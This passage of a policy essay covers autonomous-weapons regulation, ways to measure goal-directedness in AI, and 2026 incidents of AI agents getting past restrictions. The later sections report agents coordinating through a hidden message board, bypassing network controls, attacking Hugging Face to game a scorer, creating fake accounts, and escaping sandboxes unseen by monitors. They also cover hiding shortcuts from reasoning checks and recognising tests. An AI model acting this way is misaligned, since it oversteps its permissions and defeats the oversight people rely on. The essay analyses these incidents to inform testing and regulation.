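States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. The expert group's 2025 working drafts used a criterion much like the Pentagon's, covering weapons that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. The drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 the group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes as heavily watered down.

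The treaty's 128 members then met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Løvold describes how the text weakened during the last two days. The "protocol" became an "instrument" that was presumed to be binding, and then that presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

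The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the legal news service Jurist, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Ziegler (2026), a law professor, stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

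Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. The White House memorandum also justifies going ahead on the grounds that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the other side, arguing that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an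 immediate treaty mandate impossible.

Russia is right that existing law applies. A commander may not launch an attack with any weapon that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But that principle also applied to mines before 1996, and states still found it useful to agree that certain mines must be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with no more than one in a thousand still working after 120 days. A general duty to distinguish doesn't specify how long a weapon may search or how often it may be wrong. The possible gain in precision is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but a much weaker one against limits on time and area, since a precise weapon could easily comply with them.

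Mine law also offers the majority a precedent. The CCW's members agreed on the 1996 protocol by consensus. States that thought it too weak negotiated the Ottawa ban outside the CCW within about a year and a half, but the three largest military powers did not join. Løvold thinks states serious about regulating AI weapons will now have to look outside the CCW as well. They would probably get stronger rules that bind fewer of the countries building the weapons.

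### Whom the rules distrust

The details of the US directive mostly suggest that it treats autonomous weapons as tools, although requiring three signatures before anyone can build one looks like a rule for an agent, something that can find its own way around obstacles. The directive's list of possible causes of failure includes human error, coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys, enemy cyber-attacks and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The only deliberate acts on the list are the enemy's. The list does not include a weapon getting around its own restrictions to finish its mission, except perhaps as a kind of malfunction.

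The directive does require an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could reveal such a weapon. But its tests are meant to show whether the weapon works against an enemy, and they include no equivalent of the blind samples used to check drug-testing laboratories. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch the weapon off, but it does not address the possibility that the weapon might make this difficult.

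Requiring approval before development is closer to an adversarial rule, because it keeps a weapon out of use until officials have reason to trust it. But a tool's unreliability can also justify prior approval, which regulators require for medicines.

These rules therefore mostly limit what a commander may delegate to a machine and for how long, and they keep the commander responsible for the result. The defence official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The ICRC similarly wants a person to be able to foresee what an attack will do. Its ban on unpredictable weapons would cover a weapon that worked against its user, but only because it would cover any weapon that nobody understood.

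Recent US disputes follow the same pattern. Officials were planning for an opponent, but the opponent was a foreign government in one case and a supplier in the other. In a letter about the 90-day rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident so that a host country would restrict American bases or flights. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or modify an AI system the military depends on. It followed a dispute in February and March in which the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

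For most weapons now in service, this seems to be the right choice. A Harpy that dives on the wrong radar has made an error, and testing it for deception would waste money. There is little public evidence of any weapon working against its user. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that attacked its operator for withholding permission to strike. Many newspapers reported this as a real test, but he later explained that it was a thought experiment the Air Force had never run.

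The choice would be harder to defend for a weapon that planned its own way to complete a mission. Suppose such a weapon must ask its operator before attacking a doubtful target, operators often refuse, and its training rewarded completed missions. A plan that takes it out of radio range would then score well. Testers using ordinary methods might blame the lost contact on a weak antenna. To find the real cause, they would have to check whether contact fails more often when the operator is likely to refuse.

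The directive also does not apply to autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", so it would not cover a military version of the Toronto worm, the system in this comparison that most needs adversarial assumptions. Other US rules cover cyber operations. The directive does cover a drone that can only recognise radars, because it applies to weapon systems that select targets, whether or not they can adapt to any safeguard.

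### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and prioritise targets, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

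Nobody outside the investigation can yet say how much Maven contributed, but in none of these accounts did a machine choose the school and attack it without human approval. Either the software contributed through people who relied on it, or people with old information made the mistake themselves. The deaths could therefore have happened without any weapon that meets the Pentagon's definition of autonomous.

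A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have spent longer on each, since many work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. Still, human approval may become a weak safeguard when there are so many targets to approve. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could bring software like Maven under the directive, but it would not necessarily trigger the senior review, because under the current definition an operator who approves every target on a list has selected them all.

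## Testing whether a system pursues goals

A drone that loses radio contact mainly when its operator is likely to refuse a strike may be avoiding an order that would stop its mission, or it may have a weak antenna. Testers could tell these apart if they could measure goal-directedness, which is how well they can predict a system's behaviour when circumstances change from the outcome it brings about. Regulators might then use the measure as a trigger, meaning a feature or threshold that moves a system from ordinary safety rules to stricter ones. Researchers have proposed several measures and tried some on language models, but none seems ready for that use.

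### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup, while someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do given its beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, for Dennett, an intentional description shows that a system has beliefs and desires only if it explains the system better than describing it as a physical object or an artefact.

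Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A goal is the better explanation for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the program's mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism, "if the room is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

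Safety planners need only the predictions they get by ascribing goals to AlphaGo, so they don't have to settle whether it really wants anything. On that question, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, that is at least good evidence that it is an intentional agent.

### Device or agent?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it mostly takes the best available action to reach. The observer works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description, averaging over all the rules or goals under consideration. For an observer who starts out undecided, Bayes' rule then gives

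$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

One experiment applied this test to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. Each possible device was a rule that set the triangle's next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, and there are about 280 trillion such rules.

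| What the triangle did | Probability of "device" | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.92 | 0.08 |

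Rounding hides some differences between the paths. The direct path favoured "agent" by about 940 to one, and the wandering path by about 98,000 to one. The wandering path gave more evidence because it was longer and led to a balloon that was hard to reach. Neither description predicted the random moves well, and "device" won there only because it predicted them slightly better. The path that switched balloons counted as an agent's only because the researchers had allowed for agents that change their minds. Otherwise, "device" would have won easily. The answer therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer thought of beforehand.

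### Ten moves towards a goal

Suppose a system makes ten moves, each with four options, and every one is the correct move towards a goal that the observer named in advance. Random movement would produce this path with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million. An agent that makes the correct move 90% of the time would produce it with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The evidence favours the agent by

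$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{(1/4)^{10}} \approx 366{,}000 \text{ to one}$$

Naming the goal in advance matters because an observer can find some goal to fit any path afterwards. If the observer had started with 1,000 equally plausible goals and picked the one that fitted, the ratio would fall from 366,000 to one to roughly 366 to one. The result also depends on how common such systems are. If only one system in a million had goals, a ratio of 366,000 to one would leave only a 27% chance that this one did.

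Now suppose the system is a delivery cart that its maker programmed to follow exactly this route. The cart would make the ten moves with certainty, so the evidence favours the cart over the agent by about three to one. If the cart also slips 10% of the time, the evidence favours neither explanation.

An observer could invent a cart like this to explain any path. But there are $4^{10}$ possible routes, and if the observer considers them all equally likely, this one has a probability of one in $4^{10}$, the same as under random movement. The cart is a serious alternative explanation only when there is some independent reason to expect that route. There often is such a reason for an AI model, because the test, or something very like it, may have appeared in its training.

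Changing the environment separates the two explanations again. Say the tester blocks a corridor, so that three of the ten correct moves are now different, and the system makes all ten correctly. A cart that keeps to its old route 90% of the time would make each of the three new moves only one time in 30. The other seven moves fit both explanations equally well, so the ratio in favour of the agent is

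$$\left(\frac{0.9}{1/30}\right)^3 = 27^3 \approx 20{,}000 \text{ to one}$$

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) similarly lists flexibility as a mark of goal-directed agents, which reach the goal from many starting points and can usually get around obstacles. Blocking one corridor is not enough to test for this, because the maker may have stored a second route for that case. Testers need many layouts that the maker could not have anticipated and the training data could not have covered.

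### A score instead of a verdict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that rises with the strength of the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal. In its simplest example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19. Ten choices by the first mouse would favour the hypothesis that it is pursuing the cheese over chance by about 1,000 to one, while ten typical choices by the second would favour it by only about seven to one.

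Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated world, the goal-directedness score for reaching it fell, because more of the possible behaviours would have reached it anyway. A delivery robot that always arrives on an easy route may therefore provide weaker evidence of pursuing a goal than one that gets through a maze half the time.

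Researchers have suggested that an empirical measure could help companies and other researchers track how goal-directed AI systems are. The measure's score depends heavily on which outcomes the tester measures, so a system that strongly pursues an outcome the tester didn't measure may score close to zero. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. The calculation may be impractical for large systems.

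### How hard language models try

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by measuring how much of its ability a model uses:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of ability} - \text{random result}}$$

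For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and a model that makes full use of its measuring skill should reach 18 cm. If it reaches 17 cm, it scores two-thirds, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm expected. A less skilled model can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, with 30 runs of each task and subtask. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure them any number of times, with a typical error of about 10%. The researchers first tested how well each model could measure, plan and build separately. They then simulated how well it would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully, and compared this with its actual performance.

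No model scored a clear 1 on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they stayed well below what its skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

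All eight models are now well out of date. The study also left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, because they often made up the simulated world's replies. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current AI agents, although the method could still be useful.

A more basic problem with using the score as a trigger is that it measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A low score could therefore partly reflect strong pursuit of an unstated goal. Regulators should worry more about unstated goals, since the drone's operator never told it to avoid refusals.

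### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal workings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. About 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the model had not memorised a route.

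The researchers also put keys in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The best classifier identified up to about three-quarters of the squares correctly, and tended to place the goal near its true position but often not exactly on it. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map. A tester who watched only the model's behaviour might have concluded that it wasn't seeking the goal,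 when it may have been seeking it in slightly the wrong place.

This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The real grid still accounted for more of the model's moves than the reconstructed grid did. Some matches must also be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good in open grids. The researchers also did not establish that the model uses the map. When they altered the activations at the positions where they had found the map, one layer at a time, the model's choices did not change.

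Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, partly because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. But because they tested only the weights of tiny networks, their result is only weak evidence against the findings of Arghal and colleagues, who examined a large model's activity during a task.

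### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can test whether a system pursues goals. They imagine replacing the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour fits craving cheese and being indifferent to it equally well. MacDermott's measure scores a system zero for any outcome it cannot affect, which seems right for a stone, but a hungry mouse in a grid without cheese would also score zero. A low score may therefore mean only that a system cannot yet act on a goal, so regulators should let the score expire when the system gets new tools or abilities, much as approvals for Bt crops expire.

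Whether a system seems to pursue goals also depends on how the observer describes it. A mouse that runs to the cheese could be described as wanting that piece, any cheese or just food. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) adds that observers can plausibly draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings in many places, and that the choice can decide whether the system counts as an agent. A language model may look like a device when it only writes text, but like an agent when it is connected to a program that runs its commands. Regulators can avoid much of this ambiguity by testing the system people will use, with all its tools connected.

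Groups of agents make the boundary harder to draw. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal they got from another AI agent, which was to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A tester who examined each agent alone for a goal named in advance could easily have missed this one. Rajcic and Søgaard show that the calculations quickly become intractable when agents respond to each other, and recommend watching groups of agents in realistic simulations instead.

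Another objection comes from a proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) that for any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goal and beliefs makes it the only optimal behaviour. The proof works by assigning the system the belief that it will fail for ever unless it does exactly what it does. Even the delivery cart is perfectly rational under that description. But an observer has to see the behaviour before constructing such an explanation, so the explanation can't be used to predict it, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often be useful. The theorem rules out a test that accepts any goal at all, but a test could still work if investigators specify a few simple goals in advance and then change the environment.

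A thermostat could pass a test of whether a system still reaches its goal when it meets an obstacle. If somebody opens a window, the thermostat runs the heating for longer and may still reach the chosen temperature. Some researchers accept that a thermostat is a simple agent, and others say it only behaves like one. A regulator can avoid this dispute by trying other obstacles. A candle under the sensor will leave the house cold, because the thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. The range of obstacles a system can get around and the harm it can do afterwards both matter more than whether it passes once.

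Even a tester who knows a system's goal cannot fully predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved this with an imaginary medical AI that always chooses the treatment it expects to work best. Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. It then treats patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. One set of beliefs about the disease, consistent with everything the AI has seen, implies that A would work for 20% of these patients and B for 80%. Another set, equally consistent, implies 80% for A and 40% for B. The AI would choose B under the first set and A under the second, and a tester who knows its goal and has watched unlimited earlier decisions cannot tell which it will choose.

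Testing can't easily show that an AI isn't hiding anything, because a system that recognises a test can behave as a harmless tool would. The agent and tool descriptions then predict the same behaviour, so more tests of the same kind add no evidence for either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the system says it believes. AI agents take more actions than chatbots, which gives testers more chances to observe such a contradiction.

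### Do regulators need the measure?

Regulators mostly need to know whether a system gets past safeguards, and they can test this without deciding whether it has goals. A tester can give an AI agent a task, add an obstacle such as a missing permission, and record whether the agent stops, asks for help or finds another route. The tester then repeats the test with different obstacles. By this standard, an insect population that evolves resistance gets around a defence, while the abandoned copies of the Conficker worm did not get around the patch.

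Such a test needs a control, as the experiment with the keys shows. The model picked up the key every time it needed one and 17% of the time when it didn't, so most of its key-collecting depended on the goal, but some was probably habit. To distinguish goal pursuit from habit in an AI agent, testers can leave the obstacle in place and remove the reason to pass it. An agent that breaks into folders out of habit is still dangerous, but retraining it to leave folders alone might be enough. An agent that breaks in to get something its task requires may look for another way to get it after the same retraining.

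Obstacle tests would also be harder to game than a goal-directedness score. A developer who wanted to avoid stricter rules could lower the score by making a model put less effort into stacking blocks, which would not improve safety. To do better on an obstacle test, the developer would have to make the system stop at obstacles, or at least at ones like those in the test.

Obstacle tests cover only the obstacles that testers think to try. Evidence about a system's goals can help testers choose more of them, even if it is too imprecise to use as a threshold. If testers suspect that a drone's goal is to complete missions, they can try other obstacles to completion, such as a recall order or a low-fuel warning.

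A clean test record does not prove that a system is safe. If an agent gets around none of 300 obstacles in a test, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that met 10,000 obstacles a day would get around about 100 of them. The 1% limit also holds only if the test obstacles resemble those the agent meets in use and the agent behaves the same way in both settings. Testers cannot assume that its behaviour will be the same if it can recognise a test.

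## How AI agents respond to restrictions and tests

During 2026, AI agents got past restrictions on real networks, which are closer than grids and toy blocks to the systems that worry regulators. Nobody had told the agents to do this, whereas researchers had set the experimental worms to spread. Most of these incidents happened in tests, usually with some of the normal safeguards switched off, so they are good evidence of how agents respond to an obstacle but poor evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see an agent get past one.

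### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Each agent had to attack a practice target and retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and an automatic scorer would mark the result. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

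Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them found that it could leave messages for the others in an internal service that supplied software packages. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The report is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate.

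The agents divided up the work. One took the lead and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Others ended their runs on purpose so that the rest could see how the scorer reacted.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it, rather than to steal the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, explains that within about four hours the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags, which gave them a general way to cheat. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag.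 As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Investigators rarely get such direct evidence of an attacker's motives, but it still has limits. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what actually drove its behaviour.

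### What happened when OpenAI closed a route

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the attack followed two months of smaller attempts. In May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open without internet access, and it tried unsuccessfully to get online through the same software service. Other agents began leaving notes there to ask each other for files they needed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the service as a message board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

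In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the routes they had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages. On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from accessing the internet, and the agent found a way past them. OpenAI did not detect this round of activity until 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

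These agents fit the definition of a responsive hazard. OpenAI changed its defences, and within a few days the agents were using different routes. No thief or saboteur took part, so removing every ill-intentioned person would not have prevented the attack.

The agents may have adapted in training as well as during the test. OpenAI had trained the internal model behind most of the attack while agents could use the earlier message board. If runs that used the board scored higher, training would have strengthened the habit of using it, and the habit would have remained after that route was closed.

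Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined in. Many presumably had tasks they could solve, or never came across the board. The investigators also quote one agent that knew about the attack and refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

### Other incidents in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. It reviewed 122 runs of one cyber test across several models. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

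Anthropic found four cases in its own tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found nothing else as serious.

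A month later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described Claude's unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. But some of it occurred during the company's everyday use of Claude, so the tendency also appears outside hacking exercises.

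Only some of these cases show an agent responding to a restriction. An agent that finds another way to get paywalled data it needs has worked around a restriction, but one that submits a form it should have left alone may just have made a mistake. Fortune reported one such case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Requiring confirmation before an agent submits any form might be enough to prevent a mistake like that.

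### How much models differ

Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that breaks a task's rules or falls outside its scope, and does not assume that the model intends to deceive. The counts are minimums, because the AI monitor that reviewed the transcripts may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks training methods have a large influence.

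The results of AISI's July test also varied by model. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If those 43 runs were among the 122 that AISI reviewed, the other models did so in only one of the remaining 79.

Anthropic has also compared how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Because this tendency varies so much between related models, it is not a fixed property of AI agents. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a test of one model applies to its successor, which may do this more or less often.

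Models seem less inclined to break out than before, but they have become better at it. AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made. Earlier models had managed less than 15%, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

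### Penalties that hide the behaviour

The lower figures for newer models suggest that training can reduce the tendency to get round restrictions, but training can also make a behaviour harder to see without making it much rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the open ones would have overstated the improvement.

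Training favours whatever avoids the penalty, so a model can shift to hidden shortcuts without planning to deceive, just as pests can become resistant to a pesticide without planning to. Google cited the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning was already an imperfect check. AISI found that models often cheated without writing anything about it beforehand. When it asked them about their conduct afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Models can also now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor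 was watching.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, still wants developers to keep this reasoning readable. It points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that researchers learned much of what they know about models that deliberately underperform in tests by reading such reasoning. That seems right, but a monitor should treat the absence of suspicious sentences as weak evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

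### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose an agent gets round a restriction in a share $p$ of the situations it meets. It will pass $n$ independent tests without a single failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An agent that passes 3,000 tests therefore has a failure rate of at most about 0.1%.

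But if the agent recognises 96% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 120 of the 3,000 can reveal bad behaviour, and the limit becomes 3/120, or 2.5%. The tester would need 75,000 clean tests to bring the limit back to 0.1%. The tester may not know which tests the agent recognised, so the record looks as good as before.

In December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The 96% figure is the share of runs in one pre-release test in which Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it. But a model can consider this and decide that the situation is real, or decide that it is a test and carry on as it would have anyway. The calculation depends on how often the suspicion prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened.

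Let $a$ be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and $s$ the share of would-be failures in those tests that the suspicion prevents. The limit on the failure rate when the model suspects nothing is then

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1 - as)}$$

With 3,000 clean tests and suspicion in 96% of them, the result depends heavily on $s$:

| Would-be failures that suspicion prevents | Equivalent number of ordinary tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
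|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Half | 1,560 | 0.19% |
| 90% | 408 | 0.74% |
| All | 120 | 2.5% |

Even if suspicion prevents half of the failures, the limit less than doubles. The 2.5% limit applies only if the model nearly always behaves better when it suspects a test and rarely suspects one in real use. If it also suspected a test in 96% of its real tasks, and behaved well whenever it did, it would fail no more often in real use than in testing, and the original 0.1% limit would stand.

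Testers therefore need to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it suspects. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for publishing little about this. Anthropic did use tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantial choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it gave little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, this made the choices better or worse. Even if every one of these effects had prevented a failure, 3,000 clean tests would still provide as much evidence as 1,710 ordinary ones, and the limit on the failure rate would be about 0.18%. That calculation depends on the tools' accuracy, though, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its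 limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. During AISI's July test, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that the model gave invalid reasons for this conclusion. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and recommends that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. An agent that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage, so failing a test it suspects is a test still counts against it, though passing one is weaker evidence in its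 favour.

The same problem affects the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. Recognition could explain the whole fall if Mythos 5.2 suspected 92% of the tests, never used outside files in those, and used them as often as Mythos 5 in the rest (0.39 × 0.08 ≈ 0.031). But Opus 5.5 got almost the same result while voicing such suspicions less often, so training probably explains at least part of the improvement, though nobody can yet say how much.

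### Hostile aims, persistence or poor engineering

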